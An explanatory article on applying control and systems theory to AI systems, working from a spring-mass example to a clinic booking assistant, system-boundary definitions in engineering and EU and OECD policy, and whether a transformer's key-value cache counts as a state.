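# Applying control theory and systems theory to modern AI systems

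## What control theory needs to know about a system

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies systems that change over time and how to choose inputs that make them behave as required. The plant is the process being controlled, and the controller is the device that chooses the plant's inputs. In an aircraft on autopilot, the plant is the airframe with its engines and the controller is the autopilot. Systems theory studies more broadly how connected parts produce the behaviour of a whole. In engineering, it supplies the mathematical descriptions that control theory uses.

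Control theory and systems theory developed around machines whose physics people could write as equations. Researchers now try to apply them to AI systems that learn their behaviour from data. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, trace the connection between control and AI to the cybernetics of the 1940s, and find that work on language models has sped up since 2023. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which proposes a layered control stack for companies' AI agents, calls the transfer to such agents "recent and accelerating".

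Raginsky, in *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems*, dates mathematical control theory to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on the centrifugal governor, the device that regulates a steam engine's speed. For decades afterwards, engineers described a system only by how its outputs respond to its inputs. This worked well for systems with one input, one output and behaviour that stays the same over time. It was poorly suited to chemical plants, which have several variables to regulate at once, and it could miss an internal instability that never showed at the output. Engineers addressed both problems by also describing what happens inside the system.

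### The state-space description

The central idea is the state. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes it as the smallest amount of information about a system's past that suffices to predict the effect of that past on the future. Anyone who knows the state and the inputs still to come can work out the future behaviour, or its probabilities if chance plays a part, and can forget how the system got there. A state-space description is then a pair of equations:

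next state = f(state, input)

output = h(state)

The input is whatever the engineer or the environment applies from outside, and the output is whatever somebody can measure. (In the general form the output may also depend directly on the input.)

The standard classroom example is a mass on a spring with a damper, a part that resists motion. Patel works it out in symbols in *Modeling in State Space, Equilibrium, and Linearization*. As a numerical example, let the mass be 1 kilogram. Let the spring pull it back with 0.02 newtons for every centimetre from its resting point, and let the damper resist with 0.03 newtons for every centimetre per second of speed. Position and velocity together are enough to form a state. Position alone is not, because a mass at rest at the resting point stays there, while a mass moving through that point does not.

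Newton's second law gives the acceleration. If one treats it as constant over a tenth of a second, the next state follows from the current one, with distances in centimetres and force in newtons:

next position = position + 0.1 × velocity

next velocity = −0.2 × position + 0.7 × velocity + 10 × force

The output is the position if the sensor measures only position. The tenth-of-a-second step is an approximation, and Patel warns that it is accurate only when the step is short compared with the time the system takes to change.

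### What the description makes it possible to prove

If we pull the mass 10 centimetres out and release it, applying no further force, the equations give positions of 10, 10, 9.8 and 9.46 centimetres over the first steps, 5.9 after one second and about 0.1 after five. The mass returns to its resting point, which is an equilibrium, a state the system stays in if nothing disturbs it. In control theory, stability is this tendency to stay near a reference behaviour, or return to it, after a disturbance.

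The four coefficients that multiply position and velocity determine whether disturbances die out in every run, which a single run can't show. They imply that any free motion of this mass is a sum of two parts, one of which shrinks to 90% of its size at each step and the other to 80%. (After k steps, the position in the run above is 20 × 0.9^k − 10 × 0.8^k centimetres.) Both factors are below 1, so every disturbance dies out, whatever its size. Engineers want the theory largely for results like this, where a short calculation covers every possible run.

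Stability is a property of a particular reference behaviour, and one system can have several such behaviours. Patel's example is a rigid pendulum, which can rest hanging down or balanced upright. The displacement caused by a small push dies out in the first position and grows in the second, though the equation of motion is the same. The pendulum is also nonlinear, meaning its response is not simply proportional to its state and input, so a linear calculation holds only close to each equilibrium.

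Feedback means choosing the next input from measurements of earlier outputs. If somebody leans on the mass with a steady 0.1 newtons, the spring alone lets it settle 5 centimetres off centre. Adding a controller that reads the position ten times a second and pushes back with 0.08 newtons per centimetre of displacement raises the total resistance to 0.10 newtons per centimetre, so the mass settles 1 centimetre off. The controller needs no information about who is leaning or how hard. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* give the general rule that when the controller gain (the strength of the correction) is large, the output follows its target closely and disturbances have little effect.

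Feedback can also ruin a stable system. If someone wires the controller backwards, so that it pushes outwards with 0.03 newtons per centimetre, it overpowers the spring, and a displacement of 1 centimetre grows to about 4 in five seconds and goes on growing. Even a push in the right direction can be too strong. At 0.30 newtons per centimetre the equations above give swings that get larger each time, because each correction rests on a reading that is already out of date. (The exact limit depends on the time step.)

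A system is controllable if some input can take it from any starting state to any desired state in a finite time (Kalman's definition, quoted in Gilbert 1963). Suppose the mass is at rest in the centre and we want it at rest at 5 centimetres two steps later. A push of 5 newtons for the first tenth of a second and a pull of 3.5 newtons for the next tenth does this exactly. Kalman's test checks whether the inputs can reach every other target too. One newton applied now changes position and velocity by (0, 10) one step later and by (1, 7) two steps later. Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so two pushes or pulls of the right size can produce any combination of position and velocity.

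That result assumes unlimited force. If the motor can exert at most 0.1 newtons, no sequence of pushes can move the mass from rest at the centre to more than 5 centimetres away. The reachable set is the set of all states that some allowed input can produce from a given start. Calling a system controllable is therefore precise only if we specify the allowed inputs and the targets of interest.

A system is observable if one can work out its state from its inputs and outputs. The position sensor measures only position, but two readings of 10 and 9.8 centimetres, taken a tenth of a second apart, show that the mass was moving inwards at 2 centimetres per second. Position and velocity together make up the whole state. If we detached the spring and used a sensor that measures only speed, position would no longer affect the readings, so no amount of measurement could recover it.

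Kalman's main theorem is that experiments comparing a linear system's inputs with its outputs identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. If the same box held a second mass that neither the force nor the sensor could reach, no such experiment would reveal it, even if it were shaking hard enough to break apart. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about the corresponding nonlinear problems. Later researchers extended the definitions to nonlinear systems, which include neural networks, but the short tests used above do not fully apply to them.

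### Networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Each layer of the network multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sums, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The results become the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights automatically by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it.

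Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "Your appointment is on", it might give 0.2 to "Monday", 0.15 to "Tuesday" and almost 0 to "purple". A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

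Most current language models are transformers, a network design that Nosrati and colleagues date to 2017. In its main component, attention, the network computes how relevant every earlier token is to each token and mixes in information from those earlier tokens in proportion to their relevance. This is how the "it" in "can you move it to Friday" can carry information about an appointment mentioned three sentences earlier. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) describes large language models as having only two time scales, a long and expensive training phase and a fast phase of use that does not change the weights. With the weights fixed, a conversation mainly changes the text that the model receives.

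An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program lists the available tools, such as a web search or a database, in the model's input. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, the program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. An agent may also have a memory, such as a file of notes that the program saves and loads later. The AI model is the trained network alone, while the AI system also includes the prompts, tools, memory and interface.

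A clinic might use such a system to handle appointments. The system has a language model, a tool that can read and write the clinic's calendar, and notes kept between sessions. A patient writes to ask whether she can move Thursday's appointment to next week, after four. The program gives the model the clinic's standing instructions, the notes on this patient ("prefers Dr Osei; needs step-free access") and her message. The model uses the calendar tool to find free slots, offers her two, and books the one she chooses. It then adds a line to the notes, which will affect how the system handles her next request months later.

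The questions asked of the spring all have a counterpart here. If a patient sends something confusing or hostile, does the assistant go back to normal handling afterwards, or does a bad line in the notes make every later session a little worse? Is there, for every free slot, some ordinary request that gets it booked? Can the staff work out what the assistant is carrying forward about a patient from the conversations and the calendar alone? ("AI control" is also the name of a safety research programme concerned with preventing harm from models that might work against their operators, which is a different use of the word.)

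### Why engineers want the theory, and what stands in the way

Testing the assistant on 5,000 conversations would show the clinic how it behaved only in those conversations, while a result like the one for the spring would cover every conversation. Carmen Amo Alonso, an aerospace and control engineer who contributed to the report by Fellous and colleagues, points to aviation and the internet as systems that control has made reliable enough for society to trust. She argues that learned systems need the same principled treatment, partly to better understand how they can fail. Nosrati and colleagues list parallels between language models and controlled machines: both can be described as dynamical systems, both involve steering towards a desired outcome, and both need to withstand perturbations.

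These parallels are a reason to try control theory, but they don't prove anything about an AI model. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) states that classical control methods offer strong guarantees of stability and performance when accurate models of the system are available. A proof about equations holds for the real machine only to the extent that the equations, with a realistic allowance for their errors, describe it. John Doyle, a control theorist who also wrote for the report by Fellous and colleagues, recalls that the optimal control methods of 1975 promised a great deal but failed badly on robustness, and that robust control then replaced them in most engineering applications.

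That condition is hard for AI systems to meet. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) argues that "the different system descriptions and the broader scope of AI systems" limit the direct application of systems theory. It adds that a control system can exert influence, while an AI system is mostly exposed to its environment. This contrast fits an image classifier better than it fits the clinic's assistant, which writes to the calendar. The points about system descriptions and scope are sound, and two more obstacles bring the total to four.

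Unlike the mass on the spring, the assistant has no obvious boundary. The "system" could be the network alone, the network with its calendar and notes, or all of that together with the patients and the receptionist who corrects the bookings. Disciplines define "system" differently, and a property proved for one of these systems may not hold for another.

AI systems also differ greatly as dynamical systems. A network that labels one X-ray at a time has little in common with an agent that rereads its own notes. Ullrich and colleagues sort AI systems into three classes according to how their input-output behaviour can change, and a test designed for one class may be meaningless for another.

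The clinic assistant's scope is also open-ended. The spring takes in one number and gives out one number, and "return to the centre" fully describes what it should do. Patients can type anything into the assistant, including a complaint, a question about insurance or a mention of chest pain. Nobody can list all the inputs, and there is no single quantity whose return to zero would mean that the assistant has behaved well.

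The last obstacle is the move from explicit equations to trained networks. If somebody fits a spring twice as stiff, an engineer with an explicit equation changes one coefficient, from 0.2 to 0.4, and recalculates. Ullrich and colleagues compare this with a network that has learned the same motion from data. The stiffness is only implicit in the learned mapping, so the engineer fine-tunes the network on new data, which shifts many weights. The network's developer has every weight and could in principle write out f in full, but f would have billions of terms, few of which would stand for anything an engineer wants to reason about. Ullrich and colleagues judge this move notably harder than the earlier one in systems theory from continuous to discrete time.

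An engineer who wants to treat the assistant as a plant therefore has to work in order, starting with the system's boundary, because the choice of state depends on what the system includes. The engineer then chooses the state, the inputs and the time step, and specifies the required behaviour, because stability is defined relative to a particular behaviour. The next step is to test for stability and try to derive bounds from the network's weights that hold for every input in a stated range. The engineer then measures which states the inputs can reach and what the outputs reveal about the state, and only after that designs a feedback controller, which can correct only what it can detect and influence. The last step is a hazard analysis of the organisation around the model. For the clinic, this means asking who notices when the assistant moves the wrong patient's appointment, and whether that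 person can still move it back.

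## Deciding what counts as the system

Suppose the clinic's assistant offers a patient a 4:30 appointment on Thursday. She accepts, but when she arrives, somebody else is already in Dr Osei's room. The receptionist had filled the slot by phone, and the calendar tool was still reading a copy of the calendar from the night before. Whether the AI failed depends on what "the AI" includes. The language model made a sensible offer based on text that listed the slot as free, so the fault appears only if the analysis also includes the calendar tool, which refreshes its copy too rarely.

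Engineers, standards bodies and lawmakers have all defined "system" for purposes of their own, and their definitions put this stale entry in different places.

### Definitions from engineering

An engineer using Kalman's state-space description has to decide beforehand which variables come from outside the system. The mathematics doesn't determine how much of the machine to include. The mass on its spring is a system in Kalman's sense, and so is the mass together with its controller, but the first can be stable while the second is unstable. For the assistant, an engineer could take the text given to the model as the input and the model's next-token probabilities as the output, or take patients' messages as the input and completed bookings as the output.

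Jan Willems, a Belgian control theorist, objected that the split into inputs and outputs often comes from the engineer and not from the thing under study. In his behavioural approach, a dynamical system consists of a set of times, a set of values that the signals can take, and a behaviour, which is the set of all signal histories that the system's laws allow. If we eliminate velocity from the two equations for the mass, one law linking position and force remains:

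position two steps ahead − 1.7 × position one step ahead + 0.72 × position now = force now

The behaviour is the set of all pairs of histories, one of positions in centimetres and one of forces in newtons, that obey this law at each step. It includes the positions 10, 10, 9.8 and 9.46 with no force. The positions 10, 10, 10 and 10 with no force are excluded because 10 − 17 + 7.2 is 0.2, so holding the mass there takes a steady 0.2 newtons. The law is the same whether a motor supplied that force or somebody held the mass still and read the force off a gauge. Adding a controller adds a second law and keeps only the histories that obey both. If the second law is force = −0.08 × position, combining the two changes the 0.72 to 0.80 and makes the right-hand side zero.

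This way of thinking suits a conversation. The patient's message is an input to the assistant, the reply is an input to the patient, and both the assistant and the receptionist write to the calendar. A behavioural description covers the joint histories of messages, replies, notes and calendar entries without first deciding which are inputs and which are outputs. The requirement that no two patients ever hold the same slot is then a restriction on those histories. However, a language model ordinarily gives every token a probability above zero, so almost no text is strictly impossible. A set of allowed histories therefore rules out very little, and a useful description also needs probabilities.

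The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard for systems engineering, defines a system as a combination of interacting elements organised to achieve one or more stated purposes. The elements can include people, procedures and buildings as well as hardware and software. When a clinic uses an AI model for booking, the receptionist is part of the system if the stated purpose is "patients get appointments they can attend", but probably not if it is "answer patients' booking messages". The standard also distinguishes enabling systems, which support the system under study without necessarily taking part in its operation, such as the computers on which the vendor trained the model.

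### Definitions from AI policy

Policy definitions concentrate on what the machine produces. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The *Recommendation* currently defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it ...". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments. AI systems also vary in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment, according to the definition.

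The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to cover generative AI and to clarify that objectives can be implicit. Ullrich and colleagues still use an older wording, in which a system serves "a given set of objectives" by perceiving an environment, abstracting what it perceives into a model and using the model to propose outcomes. The change matters to control engineers because a controller needs a target, and the newer wording includes systems whose target nobody has written down.

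The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses almost the same words but moves autonomy and possible adaptiveness into the definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break this definition into seven elements: a machine base, autonomy, possible adaptiveness, objectives, inference, types of output, and influence on an environment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

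In the Commission's reading, "machine" covers hardware and software, including memory, storage and interfaces. The assistant's file of notes fits inside, while the receptionist does not. Adaptiveness means self-learning, through which a system may come to give different results for the same inputs. Lawyers could argue over whether a growing file of notes amounts to self-learning, but the engineering answer turns on the boundary. With the notes inside, the same message from the same patient can get one answer in January and another in March. With the notes counted as input, the inputs were different and the model did not change at all. (Adaptiveness is optional under the Act, so the assistant can be an AI system either way.)

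The legal definition requires inference, which excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the spring's controller would presumably not be an AI system. The European Commission also excludes some software that uses machine learning, such as a program that predicts network traffic in order to allocate a satellite's power and bandwidth. A control engineer might well analyse that program with the same tools as the clinic's assistant. The legal category doesn't correspond to a kind of dynamical system, so an engineer can't use it to decide what to include in an analysis.

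The Act also separates models from systems. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, performs many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other products. The European Commission's FAQ cites the Act's recital that models are essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own. They become systems when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI system is an AI system that is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A chat product that people use for essays, recipes and code is one example. The clinic's assistant contains a general-purpose model, but whether it is a general-purpose system depends on how tightly its instructions and tools confine it to appointments.

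The distinction determines who owes which duties. Article 3, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines the provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The vendor of the language model, the firm that built the assistant and the clinic can therefore be three parties with different information and duties. The line between model and system is also not entirely clear. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as posing systemic risk, so rules about the model can depend partly on what people will connect it to.

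These definitions are even harder to apply to agents. The Act has no separate category for them. The Commission expects that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it will usually have some interface. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of agent technology with existing law, proposes a definition in which an agentic system acts "through access to tools, external systems, and other agents". *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), describes AI agents as perceiving and acting on their environment, using tools as needed. It reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents and treats them as part of a socio-technical arrangement that includes people and institutions. None of this wording settles whether the clinic's calendar is part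 of the agent or part of the environment it acts on.

### The clinic's assistant under each definition

Several of the definitions allow more than one boundary. The table gives a natural reading of each definition, and two readings of Kalman's because his description fits both equally well.

| Definition | Inside | Input | Environment | A failure that becomes invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman, around the model | The network with its fixed weights | All the text that the program passes in | Everything else | The calendar text is out of date |
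| Kalman, around the model, program, notes and calendar | Those four parts | Patients' messages, phone bookings | Patients, staff, the vendor | A patient misreads a correct confirmation |
| Willems | The laws linking messages, replies, notes and calendar entries | None marked in advance | Whatever the histories leave out | Who caused a double booking, if the histories don't record who wrote each entry |
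| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, with the purpose "patients get appointments they can attend" | Assistant, calendar, receptionist, office procedures | Patients' requests | Patients' own commitments, the vendor | Harm outside the stated purpose, such as telling one patient about another's visit |
| OECD, AI system | Model, program and notes | Messages and calendar entries | Calendar, patients, staff | The receptionist stops checking the bookings |
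| AI Act, AI system | The same parts with their hardware and interface, while the firm builds them and while the clinic uses them | Messages and calendar entries | Calendar, patients, staff | A bug in ordinary calendar software that the clinic left out as "not AI" |
| AI Act, general-purpose AI model | The trained network | Text | Every product that contains the model | A wrong line in one patient's notes |
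| AI Act, general-purpose AI system | The vendor's chat product, if the assistant runs on one | Users' text and files, including the clinic's instructions | The clinic and its calendar | The clinic's instructions give last year's opening hours |

Any choice of boundary leaves something out. A wider boundary includes the stale calendar entry, but the analysis then has to describe more parts, and nobody can write equations for some of them, such as the receptionist's habits. Results also don't carry over from one row to another. A proof that the network's output changes little when its input text changes little applies only to the network. Changing one digit in a date is a small change in the text, but it can still send a patient to the clinic on the wrong day.

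### Controllers, and systems exposed to their environment

After drawing the boundary, the engineer has to decide what role the system plays. As described earlier, AI systems are mostly exposed to their environment, unlike control systems, which exert influence. Ullrich and colleagues add that usually nobody can manipulate an AI system's inputs, and conclude that checking those inputs is essential. During operation, a monitor should compare incoming data with the training and test data, and warn downstream components when the two no longer match.

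This describes much of automated driving, which supplies most of their examples. An object detector labels the cars and pedestrians in camera images, and the labelling does not change how they move. But their list of AI systems also includes trajectory planners, which set the car's path and therefore affect what its cameras record next. They adopt the OECD's wording, which describes an AI system as capable of influencing its environment. The European Commission reads the corresponding element of the AI Act to mean that AI systems "are not passive".

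In *Toward the Starting Line*, Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017) treat the AI as the controller rather than the system being controlled. The dynamical system under control is the AI's environment, with an actuator and an observer between the two. They argue that autonomy and adaptability only have meaning relative to an environment. They describe the paper, which is about human-level AI, as speculative. It contains a diagram but no experiments, so it shows that the roles can be assigned this way but not that doing so is useful.

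Agents that use tools are a good test of both views. To make a booking, the assistant reads the calendar, compares the free slots with the patient's request, writes an entry and reads the calendar again to confirm it. Reading is measurement, writing is a control input and the request is the target, so the assistant is the calendar's controller. It is mostly exposed to the patient, who can write anything she likes. It is also the plant for the engineer who adjusts its standing instructions to get better bookings. The contrast Ullrich and colleagues draw between controlling and exposed systems therefore holds for particular signals, but it doesn't classify AI systems as a whole.

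An engineer can check which case applies by changing an output and seeing whether later inputs change. If the assistant offers Tuesday instead of Friday, the patient's next message changes, and so does the list of free slots. This limits the common practice of testing on recorded data. If the clinic replays 5,000 recorded conversations to a new version of the assistant, many of the patients' messages from the second turn on will be replies to offers that the new version never made. Similarly, recorded images can test whether a detector labels each image correctly, but not whether the car avoids collisions, because a late label delays the braking, which changes every image that follows.

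Permissions affect the role as well. With read-only access to the calendar, the assistant can influence bookings only through what it tells people. With write access, it can change them directly, though the model's weights are identical in both cases.

### Control inputs and causal interventions

Ullrich and colleagues also try to connect control theory with the study of causation. A causal intervention is a deliberate change to a variable, as opposed to an observation of its value. Their example is a traffic light in a program that predicts how other road users will move, where a causal model has one distribution of movements for red and another for green. Since control inputs are also deliberate actions, they propose treating them as conceptually equivalent to interventions.

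They qualify this because an engineer can choose a control input to reach a desired state, while interventions usually just occur. In this respect, interventions resemble disturbances, the unwanted outside influences of control theory. They class only unknown interventions as disturbances, however, because a good system should withstand a disturbance but respond to an intervention. For example, a prediction program that ignored red lights would be useless.

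The pairing works when somebody sets the input independently of what the system is doing, but it can mislead when the input comes from feedback. Suppose different people lean on the mass from the left, each with a steady force, while the controller pushes back with 0.08 newtons per centimetre. A lean of 0.1 newtons leaves the mass 1 centimetre to the right, with the controller pushing left at 0.08 newtons. A lean of 0.2 newtons leaves it 2 centimetres to the right, with the controller pushing left at 0.16 newtons. In a log of forces and positions, the harder the controller pushes left, the further right the mass sits. But if the engineer disconnects the sensor and fixes the controller's force at 0.08 newtons to the left with nobody leaning, the mass settles 4 centimetres to the left. The logged forces were also control inputs, but they varied in response to the leaning, so they do not show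 what setting the force would do.

The clinic could make the same mistake with reminders. If the assistant sends extra reminders to patients whose notes mention missed appointments, patients who get them may miss more appointments in the logs than patients who don't. To learn what effect the extra reminders have, the clinic would have to choose randomly which of a group of similar patients get them.

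Whether an event is a deliberate choice or an outside occurrence also depends on which party is describing it. When the vendor replaces the language model with a newer one, the change is the vendor's choice but an outside occurrence for the clinic. If the vendor announces the replacement, the clinic can treat it as a known intervention and repeat its tests. Otherwise, the clinic sees only an unexplained shift in how the assistant behaves. A record of the boundary should therefore include who sets each signal.

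### Fixing and recording the boundary

A workable procedure starts from the claim that the engineer wants to establish and lets the claim determine how much to include.

1. Write the claim in one sentence, with the period it covers. The clinic's might be "In any month, no patient loses a confirmed appointment without hearing about it first." (A statement of what the assistant is for, and of the conditions it should work under, is a separate task.)
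2. List everything that could make the claim false. Here the list includes the model, the standing instructions, the notes, the calendar and its copying schedule, phone bookings, and the service that delivers messages to patients.
3. Follow each output until it either leaves for good or comes back as an input. Put the returning paths inside the boundary. Where a path runs through something that nobody can describe well, leave that part outside and write down an assumption about it, such as "the receptionist enters phone bookings within ten minutes".
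4. For every signal that still crosses the boundary, record who sets it, whether the engineer can set it in a test, and what role it plays.
5. Record the versions and owners of the parts inside: which model, which text of the instructions, which permissions for each tool, who can change them, and from what date.
6. List the failures that this boundary hides, and name a person who will look out for each of them.

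Step 3 puts the model, program, notes, calendar and message service inside the clinic's boundary. Patients, the receptionist and the vendor stay outside. Patients' replies depend on the assistant's outputs, so the record also needs an assumption about patients, perhaps that they read a cancellation notice within a day of getting it. Step 4 then gives a table like this one.

| Signal | Who sets it | Can the clinic set it in a test? | Role |
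|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The clinic | Yes | Control input |
| Patient's message | The patient, partly in response to the last reply | Only with simulated patients or volunteers | Outside input that depends on earlier outputs |
| Phone booking | The receptionist | Yes, on a test calendar | Disturbance, visible once the calendar tool refreshes its copy |
| Choice of model version | The vendor | Only if the vendor offers several versions | Known intervention, or a disturbance if unannounced |
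| Confirmation to the patient | The assistant | No, since it is a result | Output |

The clinic can also check the record against experience. If the assistant behaves differently in two runs with the same recorded starting point and inputs, and the model's random choice of tokens doesn't explain the difference, something outside the boundary is affecting it. For instance, double bookings that cluster on Mondays might come from a copying job on somebody else's server that fails at weekends. The boundary is also too narrow if an input the engineer treated as independent turns out to depend on the assistant's outputs, as when patients start writing in clipped keywords because the assistant handles long messages badly.

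Repairs by people outside the boundary are harder to spot because they make the figures look better. If the receptionist corrects several bookings a week without reporting it, the assistant's error rate is low partly because of her work, and it will rise when she goes on holiday. The hazard analysis has to cover her part in any case, but an engineer who finds such repairs should either move her inside the boundary or count her corrections as failures. Incident reports can also reveal a gap. If the vendor closes a complaint as a calendar problem and the calendar's supplier closes it as an AI problem, the failure is in a connection that neither has included in its system.

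A boundary can also be too wide. If the clinic included patients' private diaries in the system because a forgotten dentist's appointment can ruin a booking, the claim would depend on information that the clinic can't and shouldn't collect. If it treated the standing instructions as a fixed part of the system that nobody outside could change, the table would lose its only control input, and nobody could use the analysis to improve the bookings.

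## Choosing the state, the inputs and the time step

After drawing the boundary, the engineer has to choose the state, the inputs and the length of one time step. This was easy for the mass on its spring, where the state was position and velocity, the input was force, and the time step was a tenth of a second. For the assistant, the choices depend on one another. If one step is one token of a reply, the tokens the model has already written belong to the state because they affect the next token, but if one step is a whole reply, they are part of the output.

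### Static, non-stationary and dynamic systems

Ullrich and colleagues define their three classes of AI system by how the input-output relationship P(Y|X), the probability of each output Y given an input X, can change over time. In a static system it never changes:

P(Y|X) at time t+1 = P(Y|X) at time t

A network that labels X-rays with fixed weights is static. The same image gets the same probabilities on Friday as on Monday, whatever images came in between. In a non-stationary system, the relationship shifts with the current input, but the system has no memory:

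P(Y|X) at time t = f(input at time t)

One of their examples is the conditional neural process, a network that receives a set of worked examples along with each question and adapts its answer to them. In a dynamic system, the relationship depends on a memory that the inputs keep updating:

P(Y|X) at time t+1 = f(P(Y|X) at time t, memory at time t)

memory at time t+1 = g(memory at time t, input at time t)

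The last equation is a state update like Kalman's. Stored data counts as memory only if the system uses it while running, so a conversation log that is never fed back to the assistant does not make the assistant dynamic.

Ullrich and colleagues make a slip in the static definition when they add that the rate of change of P(Y|X) is "constant", because it has to be zero. If the probability of the label "normal" for some X-ray started at 0.6 and rose by a constant 0.01 a day, it would violate their equation from the first day, and after 40 days it would reach 1 and could rise no further.

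Whether a system is static or non-stationary depends on what X includes. A transformer with fixed weights always computes the same probabilities for the same complete text, so it is static if X is the complete text. It is non-stationary if X is only the patient's question and the rest of the text counts as context. The distinction still matters for safety monitoring. Ullrich and colleagues note that a monitor for a static system can treat any change in the input-output relationship as a sign of trouble, while a monitor for a non-stationary system must allow for changes appropriate to the context.

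The table includes two kinds of system not yet introduced. A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each element to the next. An online-learning system keeps adjusting itself while in use.

| System | What carries over to the next step | Class | What a test has to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network that labels one X-ray at a time | Nothing but the fixed weights | Static | The image |
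| Transformer that gets its complete text in each call | Nothing but the fixed weights | Non-stationary, according to Ullrich and colleagues | The complete text |
| Recurrent network | The hidden state | Dynamic | The input and the hidden state |
| Online-learning system | Weights or estimates that new data keep changing | Dynamic | The input and everything learned so far |
| Tool-using assistant with notes | Conversation, notes, calendar | Dynamic | The message, the notes and the calendar |

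The assistant is in the last row because much of its memory lies outside the network.

### The dispute over transformer memory

Researchers disagree about where the transformer belongs in this table. Ullrich and colleagues argue that ordinary attention has no read-write memory and no hidden state that it updates, so earlier use doesn't affect a transformer's behaviour. In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, Pakniyat (2026) proves that a transformer has an exact internal state, the key-value cache. In *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, Sagawa (2026) accepts that the cache has the form of a state but objects that it grows with every token.

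Pakniyat uses a different time step from Ullrich and colleagues, and each claim is correct for its own time step. For Ullrich and colleagues, one step is one call, in which the program passes in a complete text and gets back a reply. The call doesn't change the network's weights, and the next call starts afresh. For Pakniyat, one step is one token, and while the model writes a reply, the cache holds results from all the tokens so far.

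However, Ullrich and colleagues use different time steps for recurrent networks and transformers. They show that a recurrent network is dynamic by following it from one element of a sequence to the next, but they judge transformers from one sequence to the next. If a program clears a recurrent network's hidden state before each new sequence, earlier sequences affect the network no more than they affect a transformer. The two designs therefore belong in the same class when judged on the same time step.

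When the system boundary includes the clinic's notes, the assistant as a whole is dynamic whether a step is one token or one call, because the notes carry information from one session to the next.

*Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (Haq, 2026) describes a transformer system with a much more compact memory. After each exchange, the system updates a list of 64 numbers, which adjusts how a fixed GPT-2 small, an early language model, processes the next message. The model has no access to the earlier text. On a task that required combining evidence from four turns, the best version reached 89.1% accuracy, against 88.0% for a comparison system that could read all the earlier text. This is a tie, because each system had only three training runs and the first figure had a spread of about 4 points. Accuracy fell substantially when Haq set the 64 numbers to zero or shuffled them, so they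 stored information from earlier turns. In a second task, the system rarely reproduced an unfamiliar codeword from an earlier turn. A memory of this kind might retain that a patient prefers mornings but lose her phone number.

### Why the cache is an exact state

In each layer, attention uses three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far to compute how relevant that token is, then mixes in the values, weighted by relevance. The network uses the current token's key and value again when it processes later tokens, but not its query, so programs store the keys and values in what is called the key-value cache.

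Pakniyat first proves that adding a token does not change anything the network has computed for the earlier ones. When attention updates a token, it gives every later token a weight of exactly zero, and all the other operations in a layer handle each token separately. So if the earlier tokens' numbers are unchanged when they enter a layer, they are also unchanged when they leave it. The numbers entering the first layer depend only on each token and its position, so a new token does not change the earlier tokens' numbers there or, by induction, in any later layer.

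It follows that the stored keys and values stay valid. To process a new token, the network needs only that token's own numbers and the cache. This gives a pair of equations in the required form:

next cache = φ(cache, new token)

scores for the token after that = η(cache, new token)

In a toy version, each token is one number, and each layer averages the current token with all the earlier ones. The tokens 4, 2 and 9 give first-layer results of 4, 3 and 5. When another 9 arrives, its result is 6, and the first three results don't change.

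In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalence on real software by generating 30 tokens with and without the cache on six models of up to 4 billion weights. They always took the most likely token, and the text was identical. The test was short and the models were small, but the result agrees with the proof.

Sagawa requires a state of fixed size. For a transformer, he takes the state to be the vector that the last layer computes for the latest token. This vector is enough to predict the next token, but the vector and the next token are generally not enough to compute the next vector, because attention uses the whole text. The vector therefore doesn't meet Kalman's definition of a state, which covers the entire future. Recurrent networks and structured state-space layers (trainable layers built on a linear state equation, as in the Mamba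 models) do have fixed-size states that can be computed from the previous state and the new input, although Sagawa has to make a small addition for Mamba.

In GPT-2 small, each token adds a key and a value of 768 numbers each to the cache in every one of the 12 layers, for a total of 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers. The model can attend to at most 1,024 tokens, its context window, so the cache stops growing at about 18.9 million numbers. Up to that point, an engineer can answer Sagawa's objection by reserving 18.9 million places and counting how many are in use.

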